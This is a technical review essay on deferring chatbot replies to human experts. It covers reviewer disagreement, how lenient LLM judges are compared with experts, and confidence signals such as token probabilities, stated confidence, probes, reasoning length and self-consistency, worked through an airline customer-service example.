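Competent people disagree on many legal questions. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen American professors of contract law to write questions and answers, and then to compare answers without knowing who wrote them. In one question, an aunt promises her nephew a monthly stipend equal to his wages if he quits his part-time job, and he quits. Do they have a binding contract? One good answer might be that the nephew gave up the job in exchange for the money, which makes the promise binding. Another might be that the aunt promised a gift and merely attached a condition. Salinas and colleagues write that two opposing answers can both be high quality if each meets the standards of the discipline. A grader who used only one of them as the reference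 would mark the other wrong.

The professors labelled the questions they submitted, and a question could have several labels. Of the 40 questions in the study, 24 had a clear answer, seven turned on a vague legal standard, three lacked a clear rule or precedent, and two rested on a false premise. Labels like these help to interpret later disagreements. If two reviewers give opposite grades on a question with a clear answer, one has probably made a mistake.

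Experts can agree on the quality of an answer even when there is no single correct one. When professors compared answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of their colleagues, they agreed with each other most often on policy questions, about 77 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent on hypothetical cases. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because the professors preferred Gemini's answer about three times in four. Two people who each picked Gemini's answer at random at that rate would agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent, of the comparisons. Agreement on hypothetical cases was barely above that level, but agreement on policy questions was well above it, which suggests a shared standard.

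The study's grades have two limitations for deciding when to defer. The professors had to pick a winner even when two answers seemed equally good, so some recorded preferences were close to random. The preferences also show which answer is better but not by how much, so an airline couldn't compare the gain from a better answer with the cost of an employee's time.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats forced choices as a source of disagreement. A reviewer who finds both "pass" and "fail" reasonable must choose one, and another reviewer with the same opinion may choose the other. The paper proposes letting reviewers mark every grade they would accept. In a test with five commercial models as judges of toxic language, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one the paper's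 method selected.

### What an average grade hides

Suppose four reviewers grade each of three replies.

| Reply | Grades | Average | Cause of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.6 | One reviewer misread the reply |
| B | 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | Reviewers pictured different customers |
| C | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 | Reviewers want different amounts of detail |

In the airline example, deferring is worth 0.75 after costs, so going by the averages, the airline should defer all three questions.

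For reply A this is a mistake, because the grade would be 0.8 without the misreading, and the chatbot's answer should go out. For reply B, the chatbot could ask whether the customer has already travelled, which takes none of the employee's time. For reply C, an employee's answer would be graded by the same reviewers, who want conflicting things, so the airline can't assume it would score 0.85.

The pattern of grades doesn't prove why the reviewers disagreed. The lone 0 for reply A could have come from the only reviewer who noticed an error. A one-line reason next to each grade would usually explain the disagreement, and it takes less effort than adding a fifth reviewer.

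Would more reviewers help? If the disagreement comes from random slips, yes. Suppose slips have a standard deviation of 0.20. In the average of 16 grades, their effect shrinks to 0.20/√16, or 0.05. Now suppose that nobody slips but that competent reviewers' standards differ by the same amount. Sixteen grades again give a good estimate of the group's average, but the next competent reviewer will still typically be about 0.20 away from it. More labels measure this disagreement more precisely and do nothing to reduce it. Nor do they make an ambiguous question clear, although telling reviewers which customer to assume might. (A mistake that most reviewers share, such as a wrong belief about the fare rules, also survives averaging.)

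Lail (2026) points out in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* that one grade per reviewer isn't enough to tell slips from lasting differences in standards. The airline could ask the same reviewers to grade some replies again a few weeks later. Most slips wouldn't recur, but a reviewer who wants more detail would still want it.

### How closely judge models match experts

Human grading is slow, so most of the grades in a large training set will come from a judge model. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using one:

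- The single-rubric method gives the judge the whole rubric in one prompt.
- Metaprompting first has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail.
- The list-of-items method checks each required item separately and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition breaks the rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- Prompt optimisation, with software called DSPy, searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on synthetic examples.

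They tested these on four sets of expert-graded material: student essays (PERSUADE), responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), answers about biology techniques (BioTAQ), and records of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). The table shows the average distance from the expert grade when GPT-4.1 was the judge, where 0 is an exact match and 1 is the full length of the scale.

| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
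|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The simplest method was the best or nearly the best on every set, but it wasn't the best for every judge. On the biology answers, Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 0.263 with the single rubric and 0.155 with the list of items, perhaps because smaller models struggle with many criteria at once. The report's headline reduction in error, 9 to 25 percentage points, is relative to weaker judge models on two of the four sets.

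Dev and colleagues also recruited three non-experts to grade essays and three to grade biology answers. After adjustment for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1 was significantly more accurate than the non-experts on the essays and about as accurate on the biology answers. It graded 47 essays for $0.19, compared with $300 for one person. There were very few human graders and the judge models are now old, but neither limitation changes the practical conclusion because the cost difference is so large.

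*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) supports the emphasis on rubrics. Cheap judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones when they had a rubric. Without a rubric, scores were higher and differed more between judges.

The expert grades in the RAND comparison also don't show why graders disagreed. For HarmBench, three people each marked a response 0 or 1, and Dev and colleagues added the marks to make a scale from 0 to 3. They read the middle values as partial compliance with the harmful request. But a 2 could also mean that one person misjudged a clear case, and a judge model that correctly gave the response a 3 would then be marked wrong.

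An average distance also leaves out the direction of the errors, which matters for deferral. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams (the deferrals of the title). Three people and GPT-5.4 used the same rubric to grade its answers to 43 questions for correctness on a scale from 0 to 2. The humans' average was 1.240 and GPT-5.4's was 1.442, a difference of 0.10 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The most generous of the three people averaged 1.302.

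The judge and the humans also disagreed about which answers were good. Farinas and colleagues compared the judge's correctness grades with the median of the three human grades, rounded to a whole number. They report a kappa of 0.144, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of humans agreed much more, with an average kappa of 0.60, so human disagreement alone doesn't explain the low figure.

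When the team ran the same chatbot model at full numerical precision through another provider, its answers improved. The human average rose to 1.434, and the kappa between judge and humans rose to 0.463. The judge's average over three runs of this set-up was 1.481, close to the human average, so it had mostly overrated the weaker answers. The two set-ups differed in several ways and 43 questions is a small sample, but the pattern is worrying because a deferral rule needs to catch weak answers.

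Judge models vary in how leniently they grade. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five judge models gave higher scores than a panel of 26 experts in nearly all comparisons, though GPT-5.1's scores for its own output nearly matched the experts'. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), the judge gave slightly lower scores than humans overall and much lower scores on one criterion (0.75 against 0.94). An airline therefore has to measure how leniently its judge grades the airline's own replies.

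The test of the judge should use replies written by a model. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, the judge's average grade was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers', although the reviewers' grades for a single solution spread over 23.9 points on average. In a stricter test against one expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini qualified as a substitute for a human reviewer on solutions written by people but not on those written by language models.

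### What a lenient judge does to the deferral rule

Suppose the airline receives four equally common kinds of question. Its judge model grades every chatbot reply 0.10 above its true grade, which is about the gap in the exam study. Human reviewers have shown that employees score 0.85, so deferring is still worth 0.75.

| Kind of question | True grade | Judge's grade | Best decision | Learned decision |
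|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage | 0.90 | 1.00 | Answer | Answer |
| Bereavement fares | 0.72 | 0.82 | Defer | Answer |
| Refunds | 0.68 | 0.78 | Defer | Answer |
| Travelling with pets | 0.50 | 0.60 | Defer | Defer |

The trained rule defers only 25 percent of questions, when it should defer 75 percent. It loses 0.03 on each question about bereavement fares and 0.07 on each question about refunds. The airline won't notice the loss if it evaluates the rule with the same judge.

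If the judge also graded the employees' replies and overrated them by 0.10, the two errors would cancel. An employee's reply on bereavement fares would appear to be worth 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, more than the chatbot's apparent 0.82, and the rule would correctly defer. But the errors don't cancel if the judge overrates weak answers more than strong ones, as in the exam study. If it adds 0.10 to the chatbot's 0.72 but only 0.02 to the employee's 0.85, the chatbot's reply appears to be worth 0.82 and the employee's 0.87 − 0.10 = 0.77, so the rule keeps a question it should defer.

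A small set of human grades can correct this kind of average error. Suppose reviewers and the judge both grade a random sample of 100 chatbot replies, and the differences between their grades have a standard deviation of 0.25. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.025, so the airline can estimate the judge's leniency to within about 0.05 and subtract it. A regression that predicts the human grade from the judge's grade could also correct for extra generosity to weak answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that a layer fitted to human labels would correct for such an offset.

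A hundred grades are too few to estimate much more than that. If the airline divides them among the four kinds of question, each estimate is uncertain by about 0.10, which is as large as the leniency. Subtracting a constant also leaves the order of the replies unchanged. If the judge gives 0.9 to good and bad replies alike, no adjustment to its grades can separate them, and the airline needs a better judge. Ilia and Aziz found that about 100 human grades per setting were enough to distinguish good judges from bad ones.

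The sample that reviewers check must include replies that the judge graded highly. If reviewers check only the low grades, they will miss a lenient judge's worst errors, which are high grades given to bad replies. The rule will learn to send those replies.

### Choosing which answers experts should grade

After measuring the judge's average error, the airline may have some expert time left to improve individual grades. The obvious plan is to send experts the replies about which the judge is least certain. Lail's objection is that a judge can be uncertain because it doesn't know what experts would say, or because it correctly expects them to disagree. Expert labels help in the first case and are largely wasted in the second. (The experts here only grade replies. They don't answer the customer.)

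In Lail's method, the judge predicts how a pool of experts would split, for example half "pass" and half "fail". A regression on existing labels estimates how many real labels that prediction is worth. If it is worth five, a reply that no expert has graded starts with 2.5 passes and 2.5 fails, and one expert's "pass" raises the estimated pass rate from 0.50 to 3.5/6, or 0.58. If a reply with the same prediction already has five real passes and five real fails, one more "pass" raises its estimate only to 8.5/16, or 0.53.

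Both replies stand at 50–50, so a ranking by total uncertainty treats them as equal. Lail divides that uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + expected information from one more label

The second part is larger for the reply without labels, so that reply goes to the expert first.

Lail tested the separation on 500 unfair three-sided dice. The judge, GPT-5.6-terra, read a description of each die and predicted how its rolls would fall, with the rolls standing in for expert labels. The estimate of the judge's ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the judge's actual error and at only 0.08 with the true unpredictability of the die. The judge's stated confidence did not work as a measure of its ignorance. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die, and 15 when the description made the judge's predictions almost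 exactly right.

A second test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people on whether one sentence follows from the other. When a tenth of the pairs were sent for more labels, the new ranking removed 15.0 units of error, while ranking by total uncertainty removed 8.2. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which is too close to 15.0 to favour the more complicated method. Lail attributes this to the judge being about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so that only the number of labels distinguished them. Neither test involved free-form answers.

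For now, an airline could reasonably start with the replies that have the fewest labels. It should keep these separate from the random sample used to measure the judge's leniency, because replies with few labels may not be typical of the rest.

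## Confidence signals from a single answer

Once the airline has graded past replies, it can look for a deferral signal that predicts the grade of a live one. The signals that take the least computation come from the single answer the chatbot has just drafted. They differ mainly in how much access to the model they require.

| Signal | What the system computes | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
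|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Product, average or minimum over the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | Token probabilities | One short query |
| Stated confidence | The number that the model writes when asked | Text only | A few tokens or one short query |
| Hidden-state classifier | A score from the model's internal activations | The model's weights | Almost none after training |
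| Reasoning length | Number of tokens the model generates | A token count | None |

Researchers often judge a signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a signal can have a high AUROC even if all its scores are far too high. Calculating it also requires answers that are right or wrong, so most of the evidence comes from questions with a checkable final answer.

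### Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so these signals take almost no extra computation. Combining the probabilities into one number is difficult because different methods can rank the same replies differently. Suppose one reply has five tokens at 0.9 each and another has fifty at 0.97. The product of the probabilities is higher for the short reply (0.59 versus 0.22), but the average per token is higher for the long one (0.97 versus 0.90).

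Gupta and colleagues observed both biases when FLAN-T5 Base, a small model, translated French into English and could defer to a larger model. The product deferred too many long translations, and the average deferred too many short ones. (Length did carry some information. The longest translations often got stuck repeating a phrase, and those needed a better model.)

The product and the average can also hide one doubtful word among many safe ones. Suppose a chatbot writes a 20-token reply about bereavement fares. Nineteen tokens have a probability of 0.99, but "after" in "after you travel" has 0.50. In a second reply, all 20 tokens have 0.95. The average (a geometric mean) is 0.96 for the first reply and 0.95 for the second, and the products are 0.41 and 0.36. Both measures are higher for the first reply, although the one word that matters to the customer had a probability of only 0.50. The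 lowest token probability is 0.50 for the first reply and 0.95 for the second, so it correctly ranks the second reply higher.

Gupta and colleagues proposed using quantiles of an answer's token probabilities as features. Quantile 0 is the lowest probability, and quantile 0.8 is the value that 80 percent of the probabilities fall below. In the translation task, quantile 0 picked out repetitions and unknown characters, while quantile 0.8 picked out short, uncertain outputs. No single quantile worked best everywhere, so the team trained a small network on many quantiles together with the sum and average of the log-probabilities.

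The trained rule was the most consistent, though not always the best. On trivia questions, its accuracy averaged over all deferral rates was 15 percent higher than with random deferral, while the product did 13 percent worse than random. On questions in Swahili, the product did 10 percent better than random and the trained rule 5 percent better. For translation, the network learned to predict the difference between the two models' quality scores. This is a useful precedent for graded answers, where the gain from deferring is also a difference between two grades.

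Later work still uses these scores. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) define the average version as perplexity, which is high when the tokens were improbable. They also describe mean token entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. If the model writes a token with a probability of 0.6, the token's contribution to perplexity is the same whether one alternative had the other 0.4 or forty alternatives had 0.01 each, but the entropy is about three times as high with forty. Higher entropy doesn't always mean a less reliable answer, because the forty alternatives may differ only in phrasing, while a single strong alternative may change the meaning, such as "before" instead of "after".

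*IUQ* (2026) reports that token-probability methods become less effective as the generated text gets longer. It instead applies them to short answers about individual claims in the text.

Training has also made the probabilities less informative. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, had models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Many models that had been through instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, put nearly all their probability on one letter whether or not it was right, though Mistral's were an exception. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral had the same problem, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept more varied probabilities. If every answer scores 0.99, neither a threshold nor rescaling can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. An airline therefore has to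 check how much its own model's scores vary before relying on them.

### Asking the model about its own answer

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues proposed a confidence signal called P(True). The system shows the model the question and the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as the score. This avoids the length problem, because the score is the probability of a single token however long the answer is. Different wordings of the same answer should also get similar scores.

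Stated confidence is a number that the model writes, either with its answer or in reply to a second query, so it doesn't require token probabilities. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a second query, which allows a firm to score the exact reply it is about to send. According to *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), asking for a single number can let the model focus on the answer it already prefers. The paper also tests prompts that ask for two candidate answers with a probability each, or for a set of probabilities that add up to 1. In the last format, giving 0.95 to one answer leaves only 0.05 for all the others.

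Neither signal fits graded answers exactly. The question "Is this answer correct?" has no clear reply if the answer is right but omits half the required documents. The airline could ask the model to predict the answer's grade under the airline's rubric, but the model would then be judging its own work and may be as lenient as other judge models.

Both signals did poorly when Müller and colleagues tested them on long answers to science and mathematics questions, as part of a collection of 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. Responses averaged from 286 tokens on the easiest dataset to 2,403 on the hardest. Stated confidence tended to take the same few high values, and in instruction-tuned models it was unrelated to accuracy. P(True) was often close to 1 for both right and wrong answers. A third method, which multiplied confidences over the whole answer, gave scores near zero. Only agreement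 among several sampled answers was well calibrated.

The answers were long, but the grading still depended on one checkable item, either a number or a verdict on a multiple-choice option. The study therefore shows that the signals can fail on long text, but not how well they would predict a rubric grade.

Small models do no better on short tasks. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets, while accuracy ranged from 22 to 92 percent. Larger models looked better calibrated, but only because their accuracy had risen towards a confidence level that hardly changed. Their AUROC was at most about 0.66, and models below 2 billion parameters were close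 to 0.5. (Guarantees about error rates that use stated confidence belong with the setting of thresholds.)

Could lucky guesses explain these low figures? A model that guesses the right option gives a right answer that looks exactly like a wrong one, so no signal can reach an AUROC of 1. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gives a formula for the ceiling. If a is the accuracy, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and K = (a − c)/(1 − c) is the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, then

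highest possible AUROC = K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

In Shen's study, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 0.507 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If a guess is correct about a quarter of the time (c ≈ 0.25), the highest possible AUROC is 0.84. The measured AUROC was 0.519, so guessing explains only about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1.

Other comparisons favour stated confidence over token probabilities, but the result depends heavily on the set-up. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) used short answers from five open models on four question sets. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities.

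| Signal for the same answers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probabilities after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probabilities after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

Stated confidence does better than token probabilities in one context and worse in the other. The average token score was 0.149 in the first context and 0.732 in the second, so a threshold of 0.5 would defer most answers in the first and keep most in the second. A firm should read the probabilities under the prompt that generated the answer, and check its threshold again after any edit to that prompt, even an added line about tone.

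Kim and Kang also gave the models other answers to rate. Stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and it tended to be higher for the model's own wrong answers. This is a problem for an airline because its chatbot's plausible mistakes are the most dangerous.

### Classifiers on hidden states

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, at each layer. A probe is a classifier that takes one of these lists and outputs a score. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Developers train the probe on past answers labeled right or wrong, though they could use grades instead.

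A probe adds almost no computation to producing an answer, but it needs access to the model's internals, so a firm that rents a model through an ordinary text interface can't use one. It also must be retrained whenever the model changes, because the same internal values no longer represent the same things.

The training label determines what a probe detects. Farzaneh and Simeone trained one to detect when a model's answer stops changing during reasoning. They interrupted the reasoning at regular intervals and made the model answer immediately. A position counted as settled if the answer there, and at every later interruption, matched the final one. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.815 on school arithmetic. But a model that has settled on a wrong answer also gets a high score, so the score would not be a useful sign of answer quality.

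Probes trained to predict correctness have given modest results. Gupta and colleagues found that adding the small model's hidden states to the quantile features improved deferral slightly. Adding an early hidden state from the larger model helped more, but this isn't possible when an airline defers to an employee instead of a larger model. In Althoubi's experiments, a probe trained on one mathematics benchmark was less accurate on other benchmarks for six of eight models. An airline would need a probe trained on replies that people had graded on a scale, and none of these studies trained one.

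### Reasoning length as a sign of doubt

Reasoning models write out a long working, or trace, before they answer. They tend to write more on hard questions, so the length of the trace may indicate that the answer is wrong. (Making a model reason for longer can still improve its accuracy. Hospitals give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, who often do badly, but the drugs aren't the reason.)

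Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, used this signal to decide which questions to pass to a human expert. They took 500 questions from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, all with numerical answers. Their rule defers a question if the model's output exceeds a set number of tokens. To defer 10 percent of questions, for example, they set the limit at the 90th percentile of output length. No human took part, and the paper assumes an expert who is always right and answers instantly.

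Qwen3 235B had an error rate of 2.8 percent when it answered every question. When it deferred the 7.5 percent of questions with the longest traces, the error rate on the rest fell to between 0.5 and 1 percent (the paper gives both figures). DeepSeek R1's error rate started at 5.8 percent and fell by about two percentage points at the same deferral rate, a proportionally smaller improvement. It fell to about 3 percent when the model deferred 20 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 started at 3.8 percent and did not improve.

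Qwen3 answered 2.8 percent of the 500 questions wrong, or 14 questions. Deferring 7.5 percent means deferring about 38, and the error rate afterwards implies that these included between 9 and 12 of the errors. A random 38 would have included about one. The signal was therefore very good on this test, though the estimate rests on few errors. Most of the expert's time still went on the 26 or more deferred questions that Qwen3 had answered correctly, and the benefit would disappear if a real expert got ten of the 38 wrong.

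Zellinger and Thomson suggest that the way OpenAI optimised o3's reasoning may have weakened the link between output length and uncertainty. o3's outputs averaged 2,200 tokens, compared with about 10,000 for the other two models. Whatever the cause, length can signal uncertainty in one model but not in another.

How well trace length predicts errors also varies between tasks. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median trace for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as for right ones across its four benchmarks, but the ranges overlapped too much for length to identify individual errors reliably. Althoubi measured AUROCs from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. All these figures are based on exact-match grading, so they don't reflect a grader's preference for short answers.

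Length transferred worse than any other signal in Althoubi's study. Its AUROC fell for all eight models on benchmarks other than the one used for fitting. Some signals that seemed different also turned out to measure length. For example, counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3 8B's output gave an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the effect of length, this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

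In customer support, a question about an itinerary with six flights may need a long trace just because there are six flights to check. The airline would have to test whether trace length predicts the grades of its own replies. If it does, the system can defer as soon as the trace passes the limit, without waiting for the model to finish.

### A faster model in front

On the MATH questions, the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 took an average of 126 and 90 seconds, while Llama 3.1 405B, a large model without a reasoning stage, took 12 but was wrong 31 percent of the time. Zellinger and Thomson had Llama answer first and used P(True) to choose among three actions. If confidence is high, the system returns Llama's answer. If confidence is moderate, it passes the question to the reasoning model, which can still defer to the expert. If confidence is very low, it sends the question straight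 to the expert, which the paper calls failing fast.

If Llama handles a share u of the questions without the reasoning model, one might expect an average time of

Llama's time + (1 − u) × reasoning model's average time

For DeepSeek R1 with u = 0.6, this gives 12.4 + 0.4 × 89.7, or about 48 seconds, a saving of 46 percent, but the actual saving was 37 percent. The table shows results for all three reasoning models at u = 0.6. Accuracy is measured on the answers the system kept and averaged over deferral rates from 0 to 20 percent.

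| Reasoning model | Expected time saved | Actual time saved | Cost saved | Accuracy without Llama | Accuracy with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 46% | 37% | 46% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 235B | 50% | 38% | 12% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 42% | 23% | 25% | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The expected saving is too high because Llama doesn't pass on a random selection of questions. It answers the easy ones itself, and the questions that are hard for it tend to take the reasoning model longer. Suppose half of all questions take the reasoning model 50 seconds and half take 130, for an average of 90. If the fast model answers exactly the easy half, every remaining question takes 130 seconds. The overall average is then 12 + 0.5 × 130 = 77 seconds, not the 57 the formula predicts. Zellinger and Thomson call this latency drag. Failing fast removes some of the hardest questions, which has the opposite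 effect, but that effect was smaller.

The loss of accuracy is a bigger objection. With DeepSeek R1, the error rate among the answers the system kept rose from about 4 percent to about 9. To get below the reasoning model's own error rate with Llama handling half the questions, the system had to send 15 to 20 percent of questions to the expert. If the expert's time is the main expense, the computing time saved isn't worth the extra deferrals. The measured times also leave out any wait for the expert, which in customer service could easily be longer than the two minutes Qwen3 needs.

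### Confidence that grows with the reasoning

Reasoning also affects token probabilities. Farzaneh and Simeone studied a 7-billion-parameter model that runs on a local device and defers to a larger model, not to a person, when the perplexity of its answer is above a threshold. They tracked perplexity during reasoning on problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, that the small model eventually got wrong. When the probe found that the model had settled on an answer, average perplexity was still above the threshold, so the system would have deferred. By the end of the reasoning, average perplexity had fallen below the threshold, so the system would have returned the wrong answer.

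A model computes the probability of its answer given everything it has already written. Suppose a chatbot's reasoning contains the false statement that customers may claim the bereavement fare after travel. If the next three sentences build on that statement, the chatbot will almost certainly reply, "You can apply after you travel." Perplexity then measures how well the reply fits the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong.

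At one fixed threshold, the system also deferred fewer problems when it was allowed to reason for longer. It deferred 19 percent when the researchers stopped the reasoning after 48 tokens, 16 percent after 80, 14 percent after 112, and 8 percent in the main comparison, which used full reasoning.

Althoubi found a related effect by switching the reasoning mode of Qwen3 8B on and off. A linear predictor combined the probability of the answer tokens with five other signals. A higher probability counted in favour of the answer when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the weight on this probability was negative in both modes.

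Farzaneh and Simeone's method stops the reasoning when the probe finds that the answer has settled. On GSM8K, it deferred 26 percent of problems and raised accuracy to 89.0 percent, from 85.2 percent without deferral. Full reasoning with the same perplexity threshold deferred 8 percent and reached 86.4 percent. In both cases, each deferral gained about 0.15 correct answers on average. Extra deferrals would normally gain less than the first ones, so this is some evidence that the early signal was useful for selecting which problems to defer, although most of the improvement came from deferring more often.

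A fixed limit did even better in a separate test. When the model always stopped after 80 tokens, accuracy was 93.3 percent with 16 percent deferred, compared with 91.3 percent and 22 percent for the probe. The probe needed only 17 tokens on average, which could matter for a robot with a small battery, but an airline would use 63 more tokens to save an employee's time.

Stopping early can also make the answer worse. On a set of programming problems, it lowered the small model's accuracy from 71.9 to 62.0 percent, and deferring 35 percent of the problems to the larger model brought accuracy back only to 71.4 percent. A system could avoid this by using the early answer only to measure the model's uncertainty, then letting the model finish reasoning before it writes the reply that the customer will see.

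A confidence signal can also come from the whole reasoning trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that uncertainty fell over the course of both right and wrong traces, but the average uncertainty of the two groups differed in certain stretches. The shape of the uncertainty curve predicted whether the final answer was correct on mathematical and logical tasks.

### Predictors that combine signals

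Since the signals fail in different cases, it seems natural to train a predictor on several at once. *TrAC* (2026) does this for a single reasoning trace. It summarises the trace's token probabilities, then asks the model for the final answer again from the same trace, which takes only a few extra tokens. A logistic regression combines the token summary with whether the two answers match. However, both answers depend on the same reasoning, so a false statement in it may well produce the same wrong answer twice.

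Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, combined signals to decide when content moderation should go to a human reviewer. A language model labels a text or video as breaking a rule or not, or it can reply that the evidence or the rule is unclear. The predictor uses three groups of features:

- the probabilities of the possible labels, including the gap between the top two;
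- the model's stated confidence;
- flags for the two "unclear" replies.

Ridge regression combines features such as the top probability, the entropy, and flags for unclear evidence or unclear rules into an estimated chance that the label is correct. It is a linear regression that keeps the weights small, which helps when features overlap. Here, entropy is nearly always low when the top probability is high. The flags also show what help is needed, such as a senior reviewer for unclear evidence or a rewrite for an unclear rule.

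On a dataset of 1,680 English texts, the combined predictor had a higher AUROC than any single token signal for all seven models tested. For GPT-4o-mini, AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.935. For most models, removing the label probabilities hurt performance the most. Removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5 to 15 percent, so it can improve the predictor even where it would be a weak signal alone. Bachar and colleagues left out features from written reasoning because asking for reasoning made the models more confident and less well calibrated.

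The reported savings are less convincing. For GPT-4o-mini, the cost fell from $132 with the best single signal to $38, while trusting every label cost $127. But the formula gives double credit for each error that reviewers catch, because it removes the error from the count of missed errors and also subtracts its value.

The published figures allow a recalculation. The test set had 150 errors, so a missed error costs about $0.85, and a review costs 0.64 times as much, about $0.54. The reported costs imply that the combined predictor sent 148 items to reviewers, of which about 100 were errors, while the best single signal sent 331 items and caught about 103. Counting each missed error and each review once gives:

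| Method (GPT-4o-mini, texts) | Errors missed | Reviews | Reported cost | Recalculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every label | 150 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best single signal | 47 | 331 | $132 | $219 |
| Combined predictor | 50 | 148 | $38 | $123 |

The combined predictor is still much better than the single signal, since it catches nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But it barely beats having no reviewers. At these prices, a review is worthwhile only if the label has more than a 64 percent chance of being wrong, and about 68 percent of the labels the predictor sent to reviewers were wrong. Even this small gain assumes that reviewers correct every error they see.

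The results were mixed on 1,500 short videos in twelve languages. For several models, the predictor had a lower AUROC than the best single signal, such as 0.683 compared with 0.752 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The predictor had only about 800 training examples, and the videos were harder to judge.

Althoubi's results suggest that combining signals adds little to the best single one, agreement among several answers. A predictor that combined six signals improved average AUROC by 0.012 when the average included the benchmark used to fit it, but gained nothing on the other four benchmarks. Applying a predictor to a different model family could also make it poorly calibrated. One fitted on Gemma 3 and applied to Olmo 3 had an average gap of 0.343 between predicted and actual accuracy, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo 3.

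An airline should therefore train its predictor on its own chatbot's graded replies and test it on later ones. The moderation predictor relies on a short list of labels. Free-form replies have no such list, but quantiles of the token probabilities could replace it. If employees have also answered some of the same questions, the airline can train a second predictor on their grades and compare the two predictions, as the deferral rule requires.

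## Agreement among several answers

A chatbot that has learned the bereavement fare rule well should give much the same reply every time a customer asks about it, while one that is guessing will probably vary its replies. A deferral system can therefore ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the replies agree. This method needs only the text of the replies, so it works with a rented model, but the airline pays for every extra reply.

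Agreement is easy to count when answers are short. An airline might ask its chatbot ten times how heavy a checked bag may be, with random sampling turned on so that the replies can differ. If seven replies are "23 kg", two are "32 kg" and one is "20 kg", the system returns 23 kg with a confidence of 0.7. This method is called self-consistency. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) credits it to a 2023 paper by X. Wang and colleagues. Returning the most common answer also tends to improve accuracy, because it discards occasional mistakes.

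Counting identical answers doesn't work for sentences, because the wording varies even when the meaning doesn't.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy counts meanings instead of wordings. According to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it in 2024 to detect false statements at scale. The calculation has three steps:

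1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. A separate, smaller model usually makes this judgement.
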